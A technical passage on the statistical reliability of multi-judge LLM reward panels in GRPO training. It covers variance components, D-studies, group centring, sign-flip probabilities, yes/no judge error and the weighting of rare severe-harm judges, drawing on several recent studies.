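With three judges, the relative error variance is 1.67/3, or 0.56, and the relative coefficient is $4.11/(4.11+0.56) = 0.88$. The absolute error variance is $(2.83+1.67)/3 = 1.5$, so the absolute coefficient is 0.73. With one judge, the relative and absolute coefficients are 0.71 and 0.48, the same as the two intraclass correlations calculated earlier. A D-study extends the calculation to other panels.

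| Number of judges, one run each | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

All these figures assume that the same judges score every response. A developer might save computing time by sending each response to a single judge chosen at random. Severity would then affect the ranking, because one response might go to lenient judge C and the next to strict judge B. As NCME notes for nested designs in general, the relative error becomes as large as the absolute error. The example's relative coefficient would fall from 0.71 to 0.48, even though each response would still take one call. Sending the whole group to the same randomly chosen judge would avoid this loss.

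The error is often easier to interpret in points. When comparing responses, the standard error of a three-judge average is the square root of 0.56, or 0.75 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.05 points, so error alone would produce a gap smaller than about 2.1 points 95% of the time. Of the four responses, only response 4 differs from the others by more than that. The panel's ranking of responses 1, 2 and 3 is therefore uncertain, despite a coefficient of 0.88.

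### What one run or one judge conceals

The residual of 1.67 still combines interaction with noise between runs. Judge B's score for response 3 was two points lower than expected. Those two points are an interaction if judge B would give this response a 3 every time, and noise if it would give scores of 3, 7 and 5 on three runs. With one run, the data contain only the sum of $\nu_{ij:p}$ and $\nu_{r:ijp}$, so no statistical method can separate them.

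Repeated runs separate the interaction from noise, because variation between runs of the same judge on the same response can only be noise. Suppose the variance between runs were 1.2. The interaction variance would then be about $1.67 - 1.2 = 0.47$, and averaging ten runs of a single judge would reduce the relative error variance from 1.67 to $0.47 + 0.12 = 0.59$. If the variance between runs were zero, averaging would leave the relative error variance at 1.67.

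Each repeated run must produce a new judgment for the noise estimate to be valid. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 judgments by language models, with three runs for each combination of judge and response. At first, the service relaying the requests cached answers and reused them. For 99.8% of the repeated calls, the second answer was byte-for-byte identical to the first, and the estimated noise was zero. Anand noticed only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response. Otherwise, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent, and all of their noise would have been counted as interaction.

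A design with only one judge conceals more, and the effect on reliability is harder to notice. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this kind of difficulty "the problem of one". His main example has several raters but a single essay question. The data cannot show whether a student writes well in general or only on that question, so the student-by-question interaction becomes part of the signal. The error then looks too small and the reliability too high. The same thing happens when one judge scores responses repeatedly. What that judge likes about particular responses looks like a property of the responses, and the coefficient becomes

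$$\frac{\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_{ij:p}}{\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_{ij:p} + \sigma^2_{r:ijp}/n_r},$$

with the interaction in the numerator, where it raises the apparent reliability.

Brennan adds that repeating the study does not help if every repetition has the same gap. Some testing organisations support their claims of reliability with many analyses, each of a different essay question. Because each analysis covers only one question, each overstates the reliability, and so does their average. Similarly, a developer could measure the run-to-run consistency of twenty judges separately and learn nothing about whether they agree with each other. The developer can fill this gap with a smaller side study in which a second judge scores even a sample of the responses, which is enough to estimate the interaction approximately.

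*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a methods tutorial for applied linguists, illustrates the size of the distortion. Its data are simulated, so the results demonstrate the method and are not evidence about real models. In the simulation, three models rated 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs per wording, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The median Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.93 across the twelve combinations of model and wording, but the relative coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 when models and wordings were also counted as sources of error.

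Requests accounted for 67.5% of the variance in scores. The interaction between requests and models was the largest source of error, at 9.5%, ahead of run-to-run variation at 6.7%. The interaction between requests and wordings accounted for 3.2%, and the three-way interaction between requests, models and wordings for 4.5%. Comparing runs of one model with one wording detects only the run-to-run variation, because the interactions are the same on every run.

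| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per request | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Three models with one run each were more reliable than one model with five runs, and cost less. Increasing the runs from one to five for all twelve combinations raised the reliability coefficient by only 0.01, at five times the cost. These coefficients depend on treating the models as a sample from a larger set. For a developer who cares only about these three models, the coefficient of 0.93 rises to 0.98.

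### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates from twelve scores are unstable. Removing response 3 from the example lowers the residual component from 1.67 to 0.33 and raises the relative coefficient for one judge from 0.71 to 0.95. Even with all twelve scores, a 95% confidence interval for the relative coefficient of the three-judge panel runs from 0.21 to 0.99, assuming normally distributed effects. The example shows how the method works, but it has too little data to guide a developer's choice of panel.

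The example has only one prompt, so it also has Brennan's problem of one. The 2.83 that appears as severity is really $\sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_{pj}$, so Judge B may be strict about everything or only about this prompt's subject.

A training run supplies much more data. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and three judges, the mean square for responses to the same prompt has 3,000 degrees of freedom instead of three. But the mean square for judges still has two, because there are only three judges. In the tutorial, the estimated variance in severity between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the variance between the 120 requests was much narrower, from 0.845 to 1.456. More prompts therefore help the developer describe the judges on the panel better, but they can't show how much other acceptable judges vary.

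The subtraction in the formulas can also produce a negative variance estimate. If the four responses had identical means and the residual were still 1.67, the estimate for responses would be $(0 - 1.67)/3 = -0.56$. A true variance cannot be negative, so the true value is probably small and sampling error has pushed the estimate below zero. A large negative estimate may also indicate that the model does not fit the data. NCME recommends a larger sample and notes that analysts often set negative estimates to zero in the D-study. Anand does this when reporting shares of variance, but keeps the negative value when calculating error so that the replacement with zero does not affect the error estimate.

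If a developer with thousands of small groups estimates the variance between responses separately for each prompt, sets the negative estimates to zero and then averages, the result will be too high because only the errors in one direction have been corrected. It is better to combine the sums of squares from all prompts first and then estimate each variance component once.

Another option is to fit a mixed-effects model by restricted maximum likelihood. Standard software normally prevents the variance estimates from being negative. The method also handles missing scores, which are common when a judge returns output that a program cannot read. In the tutorial, the two methods gave the same variance components to three decimal places, and randomly deleting 3% of the ratings changed no component by more than 0.001.

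### The limit that one judge sets

Anand applies the theory to benchmarks, where the object of measurement is a whole system rather than a single response. The study included 42 systems, made by running 14 language models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored the systems' answers to questions from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, on a scale from 0 to 5. A fourth set contained questions chosen because systems answered them differently, and covered a slightly different group of systems. None of the benchmarks is specifically about safety.

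Adding questions to a benchmark averages out the luck of which questions it contains. It doesn't average out a judge's preference for one system over another, because that preference is present on every question. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the relative coefficient therefore approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}},$$

where $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is the system-by-judge interaction. This is a ceiling that more questions can never raise. On MT-Bench it was 0.60. To reach 0.8, a common threshold for acceptable reliability, a developer with 30 questions would need 25 judges.

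Those figures depend heavily on which judges count as acceptable. The nine included an old model, a deliberately weak one, and a second copy of another judge, run through a different provider. With only the six current models, the ceiling on MT-Bench rose to 0.798, just below the threshold, and the number of judges needed fell to five.

| Question set | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
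|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

Using different judges changed the MT-Bench ceiling by 0.2 with the same benchmark and systems. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of which judges are acceptable.

The ceiling also depended on how the judges scored the answers. On matched systems, questions and judges, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include some reference answers. In a smaller test, four judges chose the better answer between each system's and a fixed baseline's, and the ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). The judges disagreed much less about which answer was better than about what score an answer deserved. But a system won 8.6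 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the developer would have to present every pair in both orders.

In a reward for individual responses, repeated runs have the same role as questions in a benchmark. With unlimited runs, one judge has a relative coefficient of $\sigma^2_{i:p}/(\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_{ij:p})$. In the example, this limit is 0.90 if the interaction variance is 0.47. If the whole residual is interaction, the limit is 0.71, the same as the coefficient for a single run.

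The formulas predict that averaging $k$ judges divides the interaction by $k$. Anand tested this by dividing the judges into small groups, averaging the scores within each group and estimating the interaction again. Across 60 random divisions for each group size and question set, the observed interaction was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted one, with a median of 1.01. For a fixed number of calls, the best designs always had several judges with a single run each. For MT-Bench, the best use of 120 calls per system was to have four judges score 30 questions once each. These designs minimise the error once the components are known, but estimating how much of the error is noise still requires some repeated runs.

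### Components in a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variation in safety verdicts by source. Four models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve hazard categories. Excluding three refusals left 141 responses. Three language models judged whether each response was safe, with five wordings of their instructions and up to eight runs. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

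| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark's mean |
|---|---|
| Judges (severity) | 43.8% |
| Responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Each other source | Below 5% |

Severity was the largest source of variation, and the three sources that involve judges made up 73% of the total. That share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, so no single judge was responsible for it. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error of the benchmark's mean by 49%, but would require nine times as many judge calls.

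These shares describe the mean over 141 responses, whereas a reward depends on the scores of individual responses. Averaging over responses leaves the variance from severity unchanged, because a strict judge is strict about all of them, but it divides the variance from the response-by-judge interaction by 141. For single verdicts, the interaction variance must therefore have been about 54 times the severity variance ($141 \times 16.7 / 43.8$). Messing also reports that noise between runs was large for single items and almost vanished from the benchmark's mean.

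The same reasoning allows a rough comparison with the signal, which is the variance between responses in the same hazard category. The interaction's share reflects an average over three judges and the responses' share does not, so for a single judge the interaction was about $3 \times 16.7 / 20.8$, or 2.4, times that variance. The relative coefficient would then be at most about 0.29 for one judge and 0.56 for three, before allowing for noise. That would be poor for a reward, although the judges' average verdicts might be adequate for comparing models. The calculation assumes that the published shares refer to the full set of 141 responses and three judges. It also mixes responses to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same one. Messing treats the judges as deliberately chosen rather than randomly sampled, which affects how far the results apply to other judges but not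 this arithmetic.

### The responses matter as much as the judge

The coefficient is this low partly because nearly all the responses were safe, which left little variation for the judges to detect. Every reliability coefficient has the signal variance in its numerator, so a coefficient can be low because the judges make large errors or because the responses differ little in safety.

The residual variance in the example was 1.67. If the judges' errors stay the same size and only the responses become more similar, the relative coefficient changes as follows.

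| Variance between responses | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator can mistake a property of the responses for a property of the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from checklists of ten claims per question, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each claim on its checklist. It returned readable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the claims. Almost all of its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present.

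Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which measures whether the items on a test tend to go together. For $K$ yes/no items it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers that satisfy item $k$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. It equals the estimated relative coefficient for a design in which every answer faces the same $K$ items. The facet is therefore the items, and the judge does not appear in the formula at all.

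KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Even a perfect judge would have received about the same mediocre coefficient, because the checklist items were only weakly related. The close match was partly a coincidence. When Zhu added errors to the correct verdicts at random, at the judge's own rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's actual errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent and raised KR-20 to 0.522.

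In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers were equally likely to contain a claim to 0.68 when they differed widely. A judge with a 20% error rate got nearly the same KR-20 (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate (0.451) when the answers it scored varied more.

Coefficients from a panel include the judges' interaction and noise, but like KR-20 they also depend on how widely the responses vary. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten leading models of similar ability, differences between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the specially selected questions. A developer who tests a panel on a mixture of obvious refusals and dangerous recipes will get a high coefficient, but the same panel may be much less reliable on sixteen responses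 from one policy to one prompt, which is the comparison that training requires.

Brennan therefore advises reporting error variances with the coefficients. In the table above, the coefficient for three judges falls from 0.88 to 0.31 while the standard error stays at 0.75 points. Zhu recommends stating how much the responses varied and, where correct labels exist, calculating each coefficient for those labels too. If the judge's coefficient is the same as that of the correct labels, the judge's coefficient is not evidence about its accuracy.

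## Which variation reaches the training update

Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, anything that raises or lowers the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally has no effect on training. Several of the variance components in the previous section therefore do not reach the update.

### What group centring removes

Suppose every judge on the panel scores every response to prompt $p$, and the reward is the plain average of their scores. In the model used earlier, response $i$ then has the reward

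$$R_i = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_{i:p} + \bar\nu_j + \bar\nu_{pj} + \bar\nu_{ij:p} + \bar\nu_{r:ijp},$$

where a bar means an average over the judges and their runs. The overall mean, the prompt effect, the panel's average severity and its average prompt-by-judge effect are the same for all $G$ responses in the group. Subtracting the group mean $\bar R$ cancels them:

$$R_i - \bar R = (\nu_{i:p} - \text{mean}) + (\bar\nu_{ij:p} - \text{mean}) + (\bar\nu_{r:ijp} - \text{mean}).$$

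Each "mean" is the group's average of the term before it. Only real differences between the responses, response-by-judge interaction and noise between runs remain.

If judge B had scored each of the four responses in the example three points higher, its scores would have been 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the combined rewards would have been 9, 7, 8 and 4. The group mean would have risen from 6 to 7, and the group-centred scores would have stayed at +2, 0, +1 and −3. The result is the same whether judge B is lenient about everything or only about this prompt's subject.

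If the errors on different responses are independent, centring also multiplies the variance of each remaining term by $1 - 1/G$. This shrinks the signal and error variances by the same factor, so the relative coefficient for responses to one prompt still describes the reward's reliability.

A judge's severity cancels out only if it shifts every response's score by the same amount. If judge C were two points more lenient on a scale that stops at 10, responses 1 and 2 would get 10 and 9, and the gap between them would shrink from two points to one. Severity also affects the update when a score is missing. If judge B's output for response 4 were unreadable and the developer averaged the other two scores, the reward for that response would rise from 3 to 4 because the strictest judge was absent. If the developer combines scores by a rule other than averaging, such as taking the lowest, severity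 can affect the update even when no scores are missing.

### Reliability within a prompt

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels across many prompts. A judge can do well on this test by recognising which prompts get better responses, but group centring removes these differences between prompts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a platform for comparing chat models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Using GPT-5 to pick the best of the four responses achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

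Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The within-prompt part of the overall correlation is therefore $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \times 0.27$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from agreement about differences between prompts, which does not help rank responses to the same prompt.

All five judges in a smaller comparison had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

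| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Most of these responses came from different models or different system prompts, whereas GRPO compares samples from a single policy. Landesberg came closest to this in a pilot with 24 prompts and four samples from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot was small, its reference was another language model, and Landesberg did no training. But GRPO uses the same within-prompt differences that determine selection.

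Calibrating the judges' scores to the reference scale while preserving their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged. Ties were a larger problem than mismatched scales. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt.

A judge that gives every response in a group the same score contributes nothing to their ranking, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows for a reward that combines a judge with a test of the result. Finer scales can reduce such ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no verdicts on rubric criteria with ratings from 0 to 10. In medicine and science, the ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training settings, and models trained on them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. The ratings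 were not consistently more accurate, so a developer choosing a format by accuracy alone could have picked the worse one for training.

### Assigning judges to responses

Severity cancels only if the same judges score every response in the group. In the example, the error variance for comparing responses is 0.56 with all three judges and 1.67 with one judge for the whole group. If a judge is chosen at random for each response, the error variance is 4.5, because the severity variance of 2.83 is added to the 1.67.

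All three judges rate response 1 two points above response 2. But if response 1 goes to judge B and response 2 goes to judge C, both get a 7.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, instead propose a round-robin in which the judges take turns and each scores the same number of responses. They designed it for benchmarks, where the aim is to estimate a model's average score. The judges' severities, measured from the panel's average, sum to zero, so they cancel exactly from the benchmark mean using one call per response. In a test with five judges, three models and five calls per question on MT-Bench, the round-robin reduced the variance of the mean by about 30% to 35% compared with random assignment.

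That advantage does not carry over to comparisons within a training group. A round-robin removes severity from the group's average, but each response's score still includes its own judge's severity, and GRPO compares responses with each other. A round-robin is even slightly worse here than independent random draws, which sometimes give two responses the same judge. When the group size $G$ is a multiple of the panel size, a round-robin leaves the full severity variance in the group-centred scores, while random draws leave a fraction $1 - 1/G$ of it.

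Rotating the judges across prompts would work better. Judge A would score the whole first group, judge B the second and judge C the third, so each judge would score a third of the groups. Severity and prompt-by-judge effects would cancel within each group, and the error variance would be 1.67. Subtracting each judge's long-run average from its scores would help less, because it removes constant severity but not a judge's particular strictness about one subject.

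A training experiment on recommendations shows what a full panel of judges might add. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to answer Reddit requests for films, books or music that had each received replies from several people. The existing method scored each group of eight recommendation lists against one randomly chosen person's reply, much like using one judge per group. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. When the lists were scored against everyone's suggestions, training reached the same validation result in 25% to 53% as many steps.

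When the researchers trained both versions until neither improved, the pooled version was never significantly worse, and its lead was usually small. The theory predicts this if the scale of the advantages is fixed. Averaging over raters removes noise without changing the expected update, so the model learns faster but reaches much the same result. A safety panel would probably gain less from pooling, because the Reddit users named about two titles each and rarely agreed. Their replies also already existed, whereas each additional judge requires another call.

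### When error reverses an update

Enough error can reverse the sign of an advantage, and with it the direction of the update. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often judge error leaves the sign correct. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2_\delta$, a response whose true reward is $\Delta$ away from the group mean gets the correct sign with probability

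$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma_\delta\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the group-centred scores in the example were the true differences, the formula would give the following results for response 3, which is one point above the mean, and response 1, which is two points above it.

| Design | Judge calls | Error variance | Correct sign, response 3 | Correct sign, response 1 |
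|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judge for each response | 4 | 4.5 | 71% | 86% |
| One judge for the group | 4 | 1.67 | 81% | 96% |
| All three judges | 12 | 0.56 | 94% | 99.9% |

Using the same judge for the whole group reduces the share of wrong signs for response 3 from 29% to 19% at no extra cost.

For a response one standard deviation from the mean, the probability depends only on the group size and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true differences divided by the error variance. In groups of eight, ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 78%, 86%, 93% and 98%. A ratio of $s$ corresponds roughly to a relative coefficient of $s/(1+s)$, so the common reliability threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of about 4 and a probability of about 98%. The coefficients estimated for Messing's safety data are at most about 0.29 for one judge and 0.56 for three, which correspond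 to probabilities of at most about 75% and 89%.

Zheng and colleagues consider such figures optimistic. Most responses are closer to the mean than one standard deviation, and real errors are neither normal nor independent. They argue that correlated errors on the same prompt reduce the signal-to-noise ratio further, but this depends on which responses share the error. An error cancels if it affects the whole group equally, but not if it affects only the responses that open with a warning.

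Repeated runs may not reveal the error either. The researchers wrote 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans, changing the presentation but not the substance. With sampling randomness turned off, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always gave identical text the same score on a scale from 1 to 10. But its scores varied across versions of the same plan, and the average variance reached 1.72 for one set of plans, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Averaging more runs of that judge would leave this error in the update.

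### Yes/no rewards

When the reward is a verdict, error consists of passing unsafe responses and flagging safe ones. Let FP be the share of unsafe responses that a judge passes and FN the share of safe responses that it flags. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, a safe response has an expected reward of $1 - \text{FN}$ and an unsafe one has an expected reward of FP. The difference is

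$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected difference in advantage between good and bad responses is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt. A judge that passes 40% of unsafe responses and flags 5% of safe ones has a $J$ of 0.55. A judge that passes everything has a $J$ of 0, even if it is right 99% of the time because only 1% of the responses are unsafe.

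In their model of training, the share of bad responses shrinks if $J$ is positive, does not change systematically if $J$ is zero, and grows if $J$ is negative. They confirmed the boundary at $J = 0$ by training a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted test results. They conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the final outcome.

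That conclusion does not hold for every training setup. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so in the paper's analysis training settles at a strictly lower success rate. Limited training time also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that in the Python experiment a $J$ of 0.3 produced final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

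A safety judge gives the policy a useful signal only if its $J$ is positive among responses to the same prompt. A judge that flags every response about chemistry may have a good overall $J$, because dangerous responses are more common on that subject. But its $J$ on any one chemistry prompt is zero, since it flags safe and unsafe responses alike, and the policy learns nothing from it. If the reward is the average of several verdicts, the expected difference between safe and unsafe responses is the average of the judges' values of $J$, so a judge with a $J$ of zero weakens the signal from the others.

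### Dividing by a small standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences between rewards. If the responses are equally safe, those differences are entirely error.

Suppose all three judges give all four responses an 8, except that judge A gives one of them a 9. The combined rewards are 8, 8, 8 and 8.33. The last response is only 0.25 above the mean, but the standard deviation is 0.14, so its advantage is 1.73. Response 1 in the original example was two points above the mean, but its advantage was only 1.07. When all but one of the rewards in a group of $G$ responses are equal, the advantage of the response that differs has a magnitude of $\sqrt{G-1}$, no matter how small the difference is. For a group of 16, this is 3.87.

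Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also hide how many judges flagged a response. Suppose three judges give yes/no verdicts and all pass three of the four responses in a group. The fourth response's advantage is −1.73 whether one judge or all three flag it. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the division can amplify one rater's vote by a factor as large as the number of raters, which they describe as a worst case. One of their training runs with averaged rewards became unstable, but another, with controls on output length, did about as well as the version that pooled everyone's suggestions.

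This may explain a pattern in the coding studies that Gupta and Joshi review. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual responses reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups reduced it by less than 2 points. Flipping one verdict in a unanimous group creates a difference that GRPO trains on, but flipping every verdict leaves the group unanimous, so it still provides no training signal.

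As a policy becomes safer, more of its groups contain only safe responses, so judge error causes a larger share of the updates. One remedy is to skip such groups. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with almost no variation in reward still produced substantial updates with almost no useful signal. Keeping only the prompts with the most variation improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. But a noisy judge also produces variation, so this filter can select the groups with the largest errors. A developer who knows the judges' error variance could instead keep only groups whose rewards vary clearly more than error alone would produce.

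Another remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO, which divides by it, Dr. GRPO, which does not, and DAPO, which skips groups where it is zero. The evidence on dropping the division is mixed. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and found that dropping the division improved the model's probabilities without significantly changing its accuracy. Li and colleagues found that dividing by each group's standard deviation helped their smallest model. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that controls the size of the updates without enlarging small differences in particular groups.

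### Stated and effective weights

The example gives each judge a weight of one third, but the judges do not have equal influence on the update. If judge $k$ has the stated weight $w_k$ and gives the scores $X_k$, its effective weight is

$$e_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_k X_k, R)}{\text{Var}(R)},$$

calculated within groups. This is the share of the combined reward's variance that the judge supplies, and the shares add up to 1.

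The group-centred combined rewards are +2, 0, +1 and −3, and their squares add up to 14. Judge A's scores minus its own mean are +1.5, −0.5, +2.5 and −3.5. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products gives 16. One third of 16, divided by 14, gives judge A's share of the variation in the combined reward, which is 38%. The same calculation gives 33% for judge B and 29% for judge C. Judge B's severity does not affect its share. Judge C has the least influence because its scores vary the least.

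The imbalance can be much larger when rewards use different scales. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the variance of one accounts for 91.1% of the total. The stated weight can even become irrelevant. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that when agents were trained with a small additional reward, changing its coefficient over a tenfold range barely affected the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. When the main reward is the same for the whole group, the additional reward is the only source of variation, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient.

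If a panel's judges of serious harm give every response in a group the same score, a judge of tone with a stated weight of 1% determines the entire update for that group.

One solution is to standardise each reward before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA call this GDPO, for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. For $K$ rewards, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate

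$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}{\text{std}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}$$

and then standardise the results across the batch. GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, including up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. The researchers also found that stated weights often failed when one objective was much easier than another, because the model pursued the easy one regardless. Counting the easy reward only after the response had met a threshold on the harder one worked better. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also adjusts rewards by their variance and reports gains in translation and instruction following.

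These methods combine rewards for different goals, and they are harder to justify for judges that are all supposed to measure safety. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that GDPO gives a reward more weight on prompts where it varies less. If one judge scores four responses 8, 8, 8 and 8.1 and another scores them 9, 7, 5 and 2, both judges have the same influence, although the first hardly distinguishes the responses.

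Standardising does not equalise the effective weights either. In the example, it changes them from 38%, 33% and 29% to 34%, 30% and 36%. The scores from judges A and C have a correlation of 0.99, so each adds to the other's influence on the total, while judge B's scores often differ from both.

Olaleye and colleagues try to correct for this by removing the correlations before adding the rewards. In tool-use training with three or four rewards, their method produced higher training rewards than GDPO but no better accuracy on new tasks. Removing correlations can also reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, the second weight becomes negative when their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with a correlation of about 0.98, the model learned to avoid the correct format, and its format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Good safety judges should be highly correlated,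 so this correction would be dangerous for a panel that weights them unequally.

### Rare and severe harms

Effective weights matter especially for a judge that looks for a rare catastrophe. A yes/no judge that flags a share $f$ of responses has a variance of $f(1-f)$. If it flags one response in 100, its variance is 0.0099. A judge that flags a common fault in half of responses has a variance of 0.25. If the two judges' scores are independent and have equal stated weights, the catastrophe judge contributes 0.0099/0.2599, or about 4%, of the combined variance. It would need about five times the other judge's stated weight to contribute half.

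This share is an average over many groups. The severe-harm judge rarely flags a response, but when it does, the response loses as much reward as it would for the common fault. Suppose each pass is worth one point. In a group of 16 responses, the judge for the common fault flags eight, and the severe-harm judge flags one of the other eight.

| Verdicts | Number of responses | Total reward | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, each judge standardised first |
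|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 7 | 2 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Only the common-fault judge flags | 8 | 1 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Only the severe-harm judge flags | 1 | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

Under GRPO, the policy gets the same penalty for a severe harm as for a common fault. Standardising each judge's verdicts first makes the penalty for the severe harm more than three times as large. (The last column leaves out GDPO's final adjustment across the batch, which does not change the proportions between responses.)

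The larger penalty depends on how rare the flag is, not on how severe the harm is, so a rare flag for poor punctuation would also receive it. Suppose 1% of responses are severely harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless responses. Its $J$ is 0.89, yet slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, and each wrong flag can produce as large a penalty as a correct one. A developer who gives such a judge more weight should therefore also reduce its false alarms, for example by running it again whenever it flags a response.

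Changing the severe-harm judge's weight has no effect in a group where the harm never occurs. If one response in 100 is flagged, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no flagged response. Because of these groups, standardising raises the judge's average share of the variance only from about 4% to 13%. If one response in 10,000 is flagged, 99.8% of groups contain no flagged response. Training on more prompts that tend to elicit the harm produces more groups in which the judge can distinguish a harmful response from a harmless one.

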